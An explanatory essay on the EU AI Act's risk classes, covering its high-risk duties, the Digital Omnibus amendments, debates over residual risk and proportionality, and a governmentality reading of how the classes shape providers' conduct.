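# Risk-based AI regulation and the EU AI Act's risk classes, read as a way of governing

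## The AI Act's risk classes and the terms needed to discuss them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member governments sit, adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and it entered into force that August. The Act sorts AI systems into four risk classes and attaches heavier duties to the higher ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved several dates, added two bans and changed part of the definition of high risk.

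Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A software firm that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and the company that screens applicants with it is a deployer. The amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers anywhere in the world who sell into the Union and firms abroad whose systems produce output used there. It excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, and private individuals' non-professional use.

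### The four classes and their duties

The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows the classes as a pyramid, with "unacceptable risk" at the top and "minimal or no risk" at the base.

The highest risk class consists of prohibited practices. For example, an employer may not use cameras and software to infer from call-centre workers' faces whether they are bored or angry, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety. Nobody may sell or use such a system for that purpose. The Commission counts nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and predicting that a person will commit a crime based on profiling alone. The newest ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Some bans have exceptions. The police may, for instance, use live facial recognition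 in public places to search for a kidnapping victim if a court or an independent authority approves.

The next class is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. These systems are legal, but their providers must meet a long set of requirements before selling them, and their deployers must follow rules when using them.

The third class carries only transparency duties, which are set out in Article 50. If a shop puts a chatbot on its website, for example, the chatbot's provider must design it so that customers learn they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must also mark the output in a form that other software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deep fake in the course of their work must disclose that it is artificial.

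All other AI systems, such as spam filters, are minimal risk. The Act adds no requirements for this class but encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Whatever the risk class, every provider and deployer must take some measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

The usual pyramid of four risk classes is simpler than the law, because the third class, transparency, is a set of duties that can apply on top of the high-risk requirements of the second. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) leaves the transparency class out of its account because legal scholars have argued that it is not a separate level of risk. The Act's text supports this argument, since Article 50 leaves the high-risk requirements untouched. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers, for example, must disclose that it is an AI system and also meet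 every high-risk requirement. Counting four classes does no harm as long as readers remember this overlap.

### What the high-risk class demands

The core requirements for a high-risk system are in Articles 9 to 15.

- Article 9 requires a risk management system. Over the system's whole life the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them, and takes measures against them.
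- Article 10 concerns data. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the provider writes before sale and keeps up to date.
- Article 12 requires logs: the system must be able to record events automatically.
- Article 13 requires instructions that tell the deployer what the system is for, how accurate it is, and in which foreseeable circumstances it may create risks.
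- Article 14 requires human oversight. The design must allow a person to understand the system's limits, to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions.

What the Act requires depends heavily on how words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" are interpreted. Article 9 requires the provider to take measures such that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider ordinarily makes that judgment. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or better technical information. It would be hard to apply to, for example, a danger that comes from many employers buying the same recruitment tool.

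Deployers have fewer duties. They must use the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers or applicants when a high-risk system is used on them. Before first use, public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems must also write an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights.

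Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone must establish that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act calls this step conformity assessment, a term from European product law. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider carries out the assessment itself for seven of the eight areas of listed high-risk uses, including employment and education. In these cases, no outsider has to review the system's documentation before the first sale. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and enters the system in an EU database. The provider must keep the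 documentation for ten years, and authorities can demand to see it.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, are the exception among the listed uses. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards from the European standards bodies, or specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent testing or certification organisation that a member state has approved to do the assessment. Few providers could assess themselves today. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one AI standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

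For AI inside regulated products, the assessment follows the procedure set by the relevant product law, with the AI requirements added. For medical devices, this often means assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars have objected even to this arrangement, because notified bodies work under contract to the firms whose products they check.

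### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can become high-risk in two ways, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the wording of both.

One route to the high-risk class is through Annex I of the Act, which lists existing European product laws on such things as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system takes this route if it meets two conditions: it is a safety component of a product under one of these laws, or is such a product itself, and the product law requires an outside conformity assessment before sale. Software that steers a surgical robot is a clear example. The Digital Omnibus clarified that features serving only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control are not safety components, but any component whose failure would endanger health or safety is.

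Under the second condition, whether the AI in a product is high-risk depends on how strictly an older law regulates the product, and the drafters of that law may have been thinking about sharp edges or electric shocks. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue that the classification does not adequately consider risks specific to AI. They seem to be right about how the classification works, since the condition includes no test of the AI itself. The Omnibus fixed one part of the problem. A product no longer meets the condition if it needs outside assessment only because of, for example, its radio signals.

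Annex I also has a Section B, which covers sectors such as cars and aircraft. Only a small part of the AI Act applies to these sectors, and each sector's own law is supposed to incorporate the Act's requirements. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery into this section in 2026. AI in an industrial press or a robot arm can still be high-risk, but its detailed duties will come from machinery law. The Commission has to write them into that law by August 2028.

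The other route is a list in Annex III, which names particular uses in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; access to essential services such as credit and public benefits; law enforcement; migration and border control; and the courts and democratic processes. This route mostly addresses risks to fundamental rights, whereas the product route addresses physical safety. The Commission can add uses only within these eight areas, and only if their risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

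Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A recruitment program that puts every CV into the same layout would probably qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. A program that ranks applicants by their likely performance would remain high-risk because it profiles people, and the exemption never covers listed systems that do so. The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons, register the system, and hand over the reasoning if an authority asks.

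Both routes start from the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page tells firms to settle this purpose before they look at the classes. The same code can therefore fall into different classes. A text-analysis program is minimal risk if its maker sells it for sorting customer mail, but probably high-risk if its maker sells it for sorting job applications. A customer who buys the mail-sorting program and converts it to sort job applications takes over the provider's duties.

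General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are outside these four classes. The Act sorts them by capability instead of by use. All their providers must meet certain documentation requirements, and providers of the most capable models have further duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with a very large amount of computation.

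### Which rules apply when

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Omnibus postponed the high-risk stages, mainly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins, including against providers of general-purpose models |
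| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

As of December 2026, no provider yet has to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, the part of the Act that commentators discuss most. A provider that lawfully sells a high-risk system before these requirements apply to it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

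### Risk, harm and uncertainty

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm will occur and the severity of that harm. A risk can therefore exist even if the harm never happens. The Act does not define harm, but in practice the word covers damage to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 1 also lists democracy, the rule of law and the environment among the things to protect.

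Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system wrongly refuses 1 in 100 creditworthy applicants, and each of them then pays €1,000 more for a loan elsewhere. The harm is the lost €1,000. The risk to a creditworthy applicant is a 1 in 100 chance of losing it. The two parts can be combined by multiplying them, which gives €10 per applicant. Now suppose the bank takes the system to a country where it has no records of past borrowers. The error rate there might be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, and nobody has grounds for preferring either figure, so the same calculation gives €100 or 10 cents. This is uncertainty, a situation in which no one can give a reliable probability. Uncertainty is deep when people dispute even what the possible outcomes are, for example whether a wave of wrong refusals would only cost some borrowers money or would drive a whole district to illegal lenders.

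Multiplying probability by severity was also a choice. A different system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a €1 million loss also has an expected loss of €10, yet many people would want stricter rules for it. The Act does not settle how to combine probability and severity. Gasiola and colleagues read it as putting severity first, which would distinguish the two systems, but they also report finding no method of calculation in the Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines. The example was also easier because the losses were in money. Harm to a right such as non-discrimination has no obvious unit, and whether anyone can rank such harms is itself disputed.

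### Risk-based regulation and governmentality

In risk regulation, the state intervenes because an activity may hurt people, whereas in risk-based regulation, an assessment of risk determines how strict the rules are or how much effort the regulator spends. A law that bans asbestos for every builder is risk regulation but is not risk-based. A tax office that audits the returns most likely to be false works in a risk-based way, though its purpose is to collect revenue. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, one law can do both, and the AI Act does. It regulates the risks of AI and sets the strictness of its rules by risk class. It is also risk-based within the high-risk class, where each provider fits its measures to the risks it finds in its own system.

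Governmentality is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the reasoning and techniques by which states, and others, direct people's conduct. Even a form, a score, a category or an audit can be a technique of government if people adjust their behaviour to it. Under the exemption in Article 6(3), for example, the firm that makes the CV program has to ask whether the program profiles people, then write down the answer and file it, all without a visit from an official. The firm may well redesign the product to get the answer it wants. Someone who studies governmentality is interested in what a category leads people to notice and do, as well as in whether the category is accurate. The term does not imply a plot or a moral judgement, since a technique of government can protect people as easily as it can control them.

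These definitions raise three questions about the AI Act's classes. Do the classes measure how risky a system is, or do they determine it? What do they make visible, and what do they leave out? And can a scheme based on probability and severity deal with harms that are very unlikely but catastrophic?

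## The case for matching rules to risk

The main argument for risk classes is proportionality. Rules cost money, regulators cannot check everything, and AI systems differ greatly in how much harm they can do. Defenders conclude that the law should place the strictest requirements on the systems that could do the most harm and leave most others alone.

### The argument and its premises

When regulation requires a provider to test, document and register a system, the provider will usually pass part of the cost on to its customers. If the cost is high enough, the provider will not sell the system at all, and the people it would have helped lose out. The European Parliament and Council conceded in the Digital Omnibus that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" even before the high-risk duties applied, partly because of delays in setting up national authorities.

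Regulators also have limited capacity. An authority with a few dozen inspectors might examine a few hundred systems properly, but it could not examine every spam filter and video game on the market. If it tried, it would have less time for software that steers surgical robots.

The harms also differ in size. A faulty spam filter hides an email, while a faulty surgical robot can kill someone. Strict rules for both would burden the filter's maker for almost no gain in safety, and light rules for both would leave patients at risk.

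The last premise is that EU law requires legislation to be proportionate. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union forbids the Union to do more than is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives, and a protocol to the treaties requires burdens on firms, authorities and citizens to be as small as possible and in proportion to the aim. The EU's Court of Justice similarly requires the legislature to choose the least onerous of the measures that would work. The Act draws on this principle. According to the European Commission's *Recital 26* page, the type and content of the Act's rules should fit "the intensity and scope of the risks" so that the rules are proportionate and effective.

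These premises make a good case against uniform rules. They do not quite show that duties should rise with risk, because the value of a duty depends on how much harm it prevents for its cost. Telling users that they are talking to a machine costs a chatbot's provider almost nothing, so this duty may be worthwhile even if the risk is small. An expensive audit that rarely finds anything may not be worthwhile even for a dangerous system. Risk is still a useful guide, since there is usually more harm to prevent when a system is dangerous. A law could also be proportionate without four classes if officials assessed every system separately, though it would need far more officials.

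### Ebers's charge that the Act is not risk-based enough

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, agrees that AI regulation should be based on risk. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that important parts of the Act depart from this approach, so the law regulates some systems too much and others too little. Ebers acknowledges support for the paper from CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, which is a reason to check his criticisms against the law, as can be done for most of them.

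Ebers uses legal scholar Cary Coglianese's distinction between four approaches a regulator may take. It may try to eliminate all risk, reduce risk to an acceptable level, reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or balance the reduction in risk against its cost. Ebers reads the Act as taking the last approach, because its recitals refer to proportionality.

A balanced approach has to weigh the benefits of AI, and Ebers complains that the AI Act mostly fails to provide for this. He contrasts it with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which a manufacturer may treat a risk as acceptable if the benefits outweigh it. A diagnostic system that nobody can fully explain might pass that test if it is more accurate than a transparent one. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act, which also applies to many medical devices, allows the same trade-off. He also wants regulators to consider the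 harms of not using AI, such as slower growth or worse public services.

The text of the Act largely supports him. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, Article 9 on risk management never mentions benefits. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how large and how likely a system's benefits are before adding a use to the high-risk list, but this is only one of eleven criteria. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, suggests a partial reply: lawmakers allowed high-risk systems, instead of banning them, because they considered the benefits greater than the risks once proper controls were in place. On this view, lawmakers have already weighed benefits against risks, but only once for each type of use, which doesn't settle whether the benefits of a provider's particular product justify a particular risk.

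Ebers also criticizes the closed list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The list can cover harmless tools, such as one that finds duplicate entries in a dataset, only because of the sector in which people use them. Article 6(3) may exempt such a tool, but the provider must make the case. A health app that does not legally count as a medical device, however, may escape the high-risk class even if it could harm patients' mental health. Ebers would rather have the law assess the concrete risk of each system. He adds that lawmakers drew up the list with little empirical evidence, a charge whose accuracy depends on the drafting history.

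The complaint about closed lists is weaker than the one about benefits. Regulators have limited capacity, which was one reason for risk-based regulation, and case-by-case assessment uses up that capacity. A list also lets a firm know its duties before it spends money on development. The exemption is a compromise because it leaves the individual assessment to the provider.

Ebers also considers the Act's definition of AI too broad. It covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that "may" adapt after deployment, so a system needs no particular degree of autonomy and does not have to learn. As a result, he argues, predictable rule-based software in a high-risk area faces the same demands as a machine-learning system whose behaviour is much harder to predict. This would be perverse, since firms would gain nothing by choosing the safer design. Ebers probably overstates when he says the definition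 covers almost all software, because a system must also infer from its input how to generate its output, and a spreadsheet that adds up a column hardly does that. But his point holds for the more complex rule-based systems that fall under the definition.

His last main criticism is that the Act creates double burdens. It applies on top of older laws, often with slightly different demands. For example, the EU's data protection law entitles people to human intervention when a firm makes certain fully automated decisions about them. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, under different conditions. A bank that scores loan applicants may have to satisfy both laws and answer to two authorities.

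The Omnibus has dealt with part of this problem since Ebers wrote. It moved machinery to its own sector's law, which resolves one of his examples. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit duties under the AI Act where the product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duties and which products. It must also ask the standards bodies to write standards that cover both the AI Act and the product laws. The Omnibus does not remove the overlap with data protection law.

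### What Ebers would change

Ebers does not want the legislature to start again. He thinks the Commission can repair much of the Act with powers it already has.

The Commission can issue guidelines, and it could use them to explain that Articles 8 to 15 require less of predictable software than of machine learning. The wording allows this: human oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and most of the data requirements apply only to systems that providers train on data. Guidelines could also explain how the Act fits with data protection and product law.

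The Commission can go further with delegated acts, which let it change details of a law within limits the legislature has set. It can use them to add, modify or remove high-risk uses and to change the conditions for the exemption. Ebers wants the Commission to treat benefits as a separate criterion to weigh against the risks, instead of one item in a long list. He also wants it to require solid evidence whenever it changes a risk class. The Act already requires "concrete and reliable evidence" for changes to the exemption.

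Harmonised standards are the remaining tool. A firm that follows them is presumed to comply, so a standard could turn a vague word like "appropriate" into a test the firm can carry out.

Ebers admits that guidelines can only interpret the law, and that many overlaps will remain until the legislature revises the older laws. The Act also limits his plan, because the Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. A use with significant risks would therefore stay on the list even if its benefits were much larger, although the Commission could give benefits more weight when deciding which uses to add.

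### When the remaining risk is acceptable

The provider of a high-risk system has to know when it has done enough to reduce risk. Suppose the maker of a recruitment tool has corrected its training data, but tests still show slightly more errors for older applicants. The risk that remains after such measures is called residual risk.

Under Article 9, the provider must first remove or reduce each risk through design, "in as far as technically feasible". It then adds controls for the risks that design cannot remove, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It also tests the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. At the end, the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must be "judged to be acceptable", though the article provides no figure or test for deciding this.

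The Commission's original draft was stricter, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that such a rule doesn't work, citing evidence from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider costs in deciding how far to reduce a risk. The standard's European edition then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document, so the strict rule seems to have hidden trade-offs that manufacturers were still making.

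Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, taken from the law of negligence. It considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, what a precaution would cost, and how far the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Usefulness matters because a speed limit of 5 km per hour, for example, would prevent nearly all road deaths but make cars pointless. To keep the test from becoming an excuse, they suggested a principle from safety law called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under ALARP, a firm may skip a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so doubtful cases go in favour of safety.

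They took seriously the objection that engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear, and that firms making this decision have an interest in keeping their own costs down. Their answer was to give regulators and affected groups a say in what counts as acceptable risk.

The final Act adopted about half of this approach. It covers only "reasonably foreseeable" risks and those that the provider can "reasonably" reduce, and it replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible". But lawmakers dropped the European Parliament's proposals that acceptability be "reasonably" judged, that providers consult outside experts and stakeholders where relevant, and that they weigh precautions against a system's benefits.

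Teichmann nevertheless reads ALARP into the final text. On this reading, a provider must keep reducing risk until the burden of a further step would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction it achieves. Teichmann relies on three phrases in the Act. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" requires a provider to plan for predictable mistakes, such as a busy doctor trusting the software too much. "Appropriate" measures are effective and proportionate to the risk. The "state of the art" means the methods that competent providers currently use, so the acceptable residual risk should shrink as those methods improve.

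This is a sensible way to apply Article 9, but the article does not clearly require it. The closest it comes is a phrase about "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures. The Commission rejected ALARP for medical devices in 2010 and could do so again. The state of the art will not necessarily improve safety either. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point to Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted to avoid falling behind OpenAI. If leading firms lower their standards together, a test based on current practice may become less strict too.

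### A triage tool with and without its benefits

Medical triage means deciding which patients need treatment most urgently. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention it as an area where AI could do a great deal of both good and harm, because lives depend on the decision. The Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk.

In an example with invented figures, a group of hospitals sees 100,000 emergency patients a year. Working alone, the triage nurses fail to recognise 200 critically ill patients. An AI tool catches 100 of these, but it also leads nurses to downgrade 20 critically ill patients whom they would otherwise have recognised. The provider could instead sell a more cautious version, which contradicts the nurse only when its confidence is very high.

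| | Extra patients recognised | New misses caused by the tool | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Nurses with the tool | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Nurses with the cautious version | 40 | 5 | 165 |

The ordinary tool has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a serious error for a given patient. For the cautious version the chance is 1 in 20,000, and with no tool it is zero. Someone who considers only this risk would rank no tool first and the ordinary tool last. Someone who also counts the benefits would reverse that order, because the ordinary tool leaves the fewest patients unrecognised.

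Article 9, read literally, favours the cautious version, since that design is technically feasible and reduces the errors the tool causes. The provider could reply that failing to recognise a patient is also a risk to health, and that the article requires a balance. This reply works here because the benefit and the harm are of the same kind. It would be much less convincing if the tool's main advantage were shorter waiting times or lower costs. If the tool is also a medical device, its maker can appeal to the benefit test in device law, though Ebers questions how the two laws fit together.

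The reasonableness test gives a clearer answer. The law should not require the cautious version, because it prevents 15 errors but gives up 60 correct warnings. But suppose the tool could prompt the nurse to check again whenever it suggests a lower priority, and this took half a minute and prevented 15 of the 20 new errors. ALARP would then require the provider to add this feature.

The high-risk duties are still necessary even when the benefits are taken into account. Without careful testing, nobody would know whether the tool causes 20 new errors or 200, and a provider has a strong incentive to believe the lower number. The totals also may not show who bears the harm. If most of the 20 patients were elderly women whose symptoms rarely appeared in the training data, the tool would still save lives overall, but many people would not find it acceptable.

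### What the defenders have to show

The argument holds only if the risks of different systems can be compared. In the triage example this was easy, because every outcome was a missed patient. It is harder to compare the triage tool with a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects older applicants. Defenders need only a rough order, and nearly everyone would put both tools above a spam filter. But the Commission must use eleven unweighted criteria to compare a new use with those already on the high-risk list. Ebers himself doubts that the method suits fundamental rights, since in his view an act either violates a right or does not.

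The classes must also match the risks. Any list will include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, but those mistakes must be a smaller burden than assessing every system individually. The best evidence would be a record of incidents showing that systems in the high-risk class, before any safeguards, cause more or worse harm than those outside it. No such record is available under the Act yet, so the nearest substitute is the experience of regulators who sorted banks, food businesses or factories by risk long before anyone applied the method to AI.

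## Governmentality: risk classes as a way of governing

Defenders of the Act and critics such as Ebers both ask whether its classes match the risks. For people who study governmentality, a class matters because it can change how software firms work, even if it measures risk badly.

### Where the approach comes from

Michel Foucault introduced the term "governmentality" in a lecture in Paris in February 1978 (published in English in Burchell, Gordon and Miller's *The Foucault Effect*, 1991) to describe a form of power that grew in Europe from the sixteenth century. Whereas a sovereign commands and punishes, someone who governs in Foucault's sense arranges things so that people's own behaviour leads to the desired result, and may use laws as one tactic among several. In the same lecture course he discussed smallpox, which eighteenth-century officials tried to control by estimating probabilities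 and encouraging inoculation. Chantraine and Cauchie, in *Risque(s) et gouvernementalité*, note that by 1979 Foucault had widened the term to cover any way of directing people's conduct. This wider sense fits the AI Act better because the Act directs firms more than populations.

François Ewald, who worked with Foucault, applied this approach to insurance. In his chapter of *The Foucault Effect* he claims that nothing is a risk in itself, but that anything can become one, depending on how people analyse the danger. Suppose a worker loses a hand in a machine. A judge asks whose fault it was. An insurer treats it as one of a predictable number of accidents among thousands of workers that year, and charges a premium to cover them. The injury is equally real in both cases, but only the insurer has turned it into a risk. For Ewald, a risk is calculable, belongs to a group rather than one person,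 and has a price.

Robert Castel's chapter in the same book describes a change in psychiatry and social work. Psychiatrists used to examine individual patients for dangerousness. Castel argues that administrators were replacing this with a search for combinations of factors that make trouble more likely. His example is a French computer system from 1976 that collected facts about infants and their mothers, such as whether the mother was ill, unmarried, under age or foreign. Certain combinations led to a visit from a social worker, even though nobody had yet seen anything wrong in the family. Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, treats software in a similar way. A system ordinarily becomes high-risk because of its sector and purpose, before anyone has examined how it behaves.

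In *Political Power beyond the State* (1992), Nikolas Rose and Peter Miller explained how a state can direct people its officials never meet, which they called governing at a distance. The state does this through ordinary tools such as forms, accounting methods and training courses, and through experts who are not civil servants. A manager who has to report each department's profit every month will probably start to run the departments by that figure without being ordered to. People governed this way keep a great deal of freedom, but they use it within a framework that others designed.

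O'Malley (2008), in *Governmentality and Risk*, contrasts his approach with that of the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that modern industry had created a "risk society" facing dangers that it could no longer calculate or insure. O'Malley warns against treating all uses of risk as one thing, emphasising that risk takes many forms, which affect the people governed differently. Accident insurance, for example, spreads one worker's loss over thousands of others, whereas a risk score in a prison may single out one inmate for tighter control. An account of the AI Act as governing through risk therefore has to explain how it does so.

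### Four questions about a practice of government

Mitchell Dean, a sociologist, turned these ideas into a method in *Governmentality* (1999). He asks four questions about any practice of government:

- What does it make visible, and what does it leave out of sight?
- By what techniques does it work?
- What knowledge does it rely on?
- What kinds of actor does it form?

The answer to the question about visibility depends on which harms and people the Act's lists omit. The Act's general design is enough to answer the other three questions.

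### The techniques: classes, checklists, declarations and standards

Suppose a firm with fifteen employees sells software that marks school essays. The software is in the high-risk class because Annex III lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes.

The risk class affects the firm's decisions before the firm has filled in any form. Its staff know that the class depends on the purpose they state, and that a product that only corrected pupils' spelling would probably be minimal risk. The managers may drop the marking feature, sell it separately, or keep it and pay for compliance. In each case, they are planning their products around a distinction set by the legislature.

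Bertolini et al. compare finding the line to the riddle of the Sphinx, because the developer must work through a list, an exemption, an exception to the exemption and a separate route through product law. Private organisations have turned this task into a checklist. The unofficial *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) has users tick boxes for areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and education, and advises anyone unsure about the product-law question to consult a lawyer. A firm can learn its class from such a checklist without speaking to an official. If that class is high-risk, the firm faces a longer checklist in Annex IV, which sets out nine headings for the technical documentation.

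The declaration of conformity must then state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. It must also carry the name, function and signature of whoever signs, which ties the result to a person. A manager who has to sign will usually want to see test results first, so the requirement creates a demand for evidence inside the firm, even if no authority ever reads the file.

Harmonised standards set out what evidence the firm should collect. A standard might, for example, specify how to compare the software's marks with those of experienced teachers, and for which groups of pupils. The firm may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough. Most firms will probably follow the standard. The people who write it are mainly engineers and company representatives on the committees of private standards bodies, which makes this the clearest case in the Act of governing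 at a distance.

Force remains in the background, since a large firm that breaches a provider's duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibited class relies on force more openly. The law forbids a practice and threatens a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, which is close to what Foucault meant by sovereign power. But some bans also require self-assessment. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A developer has to estimate that likelihood to know whether the product is legal.

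### The knowledge: product-safety engineering

The Act's definition of risk comes almost word for word from an engineering document, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. The steps in Article 9, from design to controls to information for deployers, follow the order in which engineers make machines safe. The designer of an industrial press first tries to remove the danger, perhaps by making the gap too narrow for a hand. The designer then adds a guard against any danger that remains, and warns the operator about whatever the guard can't prevent.

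Kaminski and Selbst (2026), who explain the Act to American lawyers, say its legal structure also comes from Europe's product-safety regime. Under that regime, legislation states general requirements, standards bodies supply the technical detail, and manufacturers declare that their products comply. EU lawmakers have used this approach since the 1980s. Kaminski and Selbst add that the Act's later provisions on general-purpose AI depart from it.

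This knowledge is useful for the essay software. An engineer trained in it would ask how often the marks differ from a teacher's, whether the errors are worse for pupils writing in their second language, and what happens when a tired teacher accepts every mark unread. The firm can investigate each question before selling the product, and could fix the problems it finds.

The approach also assumes a finished product, a manufacturer who controls its design, and a harm that people can recognise. These assumptions suit a press better than a marking system. Guide 51 defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment, which doesn't cover a pupil who gets an unfairly low mark. The AI Act keeps the engineers' formula for risk but also applies it to fundamental rights. Almada and Petit (2022), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the draft law as a medley of product safety and fundamental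 rights, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two bodies of law.

The Act calls for some legal judgement as well as product-safety engineering, because a state school that uses the marking software must assess its effects on fundamental rights. But the school makes this assessment after the product already exists, and has much less power than the firm to change the design. The engineers' way of thinking comes first on most matters that affect how the system works.

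### The actor: a provider that assesses and documents itself

Before the Act, the firm had to make software that schools would buy. The Act requires other abilities too, because the firm must now foresee misuse, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, keep records that an outsider could follow, watch the product after sale and report serious incidents. Article 17 lists thirteen things that the firm's quality management system must cover, from a strategy for regulatory compliance to a framework that sets out who is responsible for what. A large company will have a department for this work, but in a firm of fifteen people somebody will have to learn it or hire a consultant.

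In this sense, a practice of government forms an actor. The law turns a firm into a responsible provider by setting tasks that the firm can carry out only by becoming an organisation that examines itself. Rose and Miller's point about freedom also applies, since the provider chooses its own tests and, within the limits of the law, decides when the product is safe enough.

The same freedom can form a less admirable actor. Gasiola and colleagues use "risk hacking" to mean choosing whichever interpretation of risk gives a convenient answer. One method is to estimate the probability of a harm only from observed cases. This gives a provider a reason to collect little data, because a harm that nobody has recorded then has an estimated probability of zero.

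A firm can also choose a convenient unit. Suppose the essay software makes a serious error in 1 of every 10,000 essays, and schools use it for 500,000 essays a year. The firm can truthfully write that the probability of a serious error is 0.01% per essay, or that about 50 pupils a year will receive a seriously wrong mark and at least one such error is practically certain. The Act doesn't specify which figure the file must contain. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make such selection harder.

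Nobody yet knows which sort of provider will be more common, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. The governmentality approach, as O'Malley says, concentrates on the plans and programmes of those who govern. It can describe the provider the Act is designed to produce, but only research inside firms could show whether real providers resemble it.

### Studies that read the Act this way

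Few scholars have applied this approach to the Act, and their evidence is uneven.

*Risky Applications*, a conference paper by Galan and Schmidt on the Commission's 2021 proposal, is the closest in method. According to its published abstract, the paper sets out to write a genealogy of risk in the draft, meaning a history of how the concept came to have its present meaning and effects. Galan and Schmidt observe continuity with EU product-safety law, and argue that private developers and standards bodies help define risk because they understand the technology better than regulators do. Both points agree with the text of the final Act, but the abstract gives conclusions without the documents or interviews behind them, so it adds little independent support.

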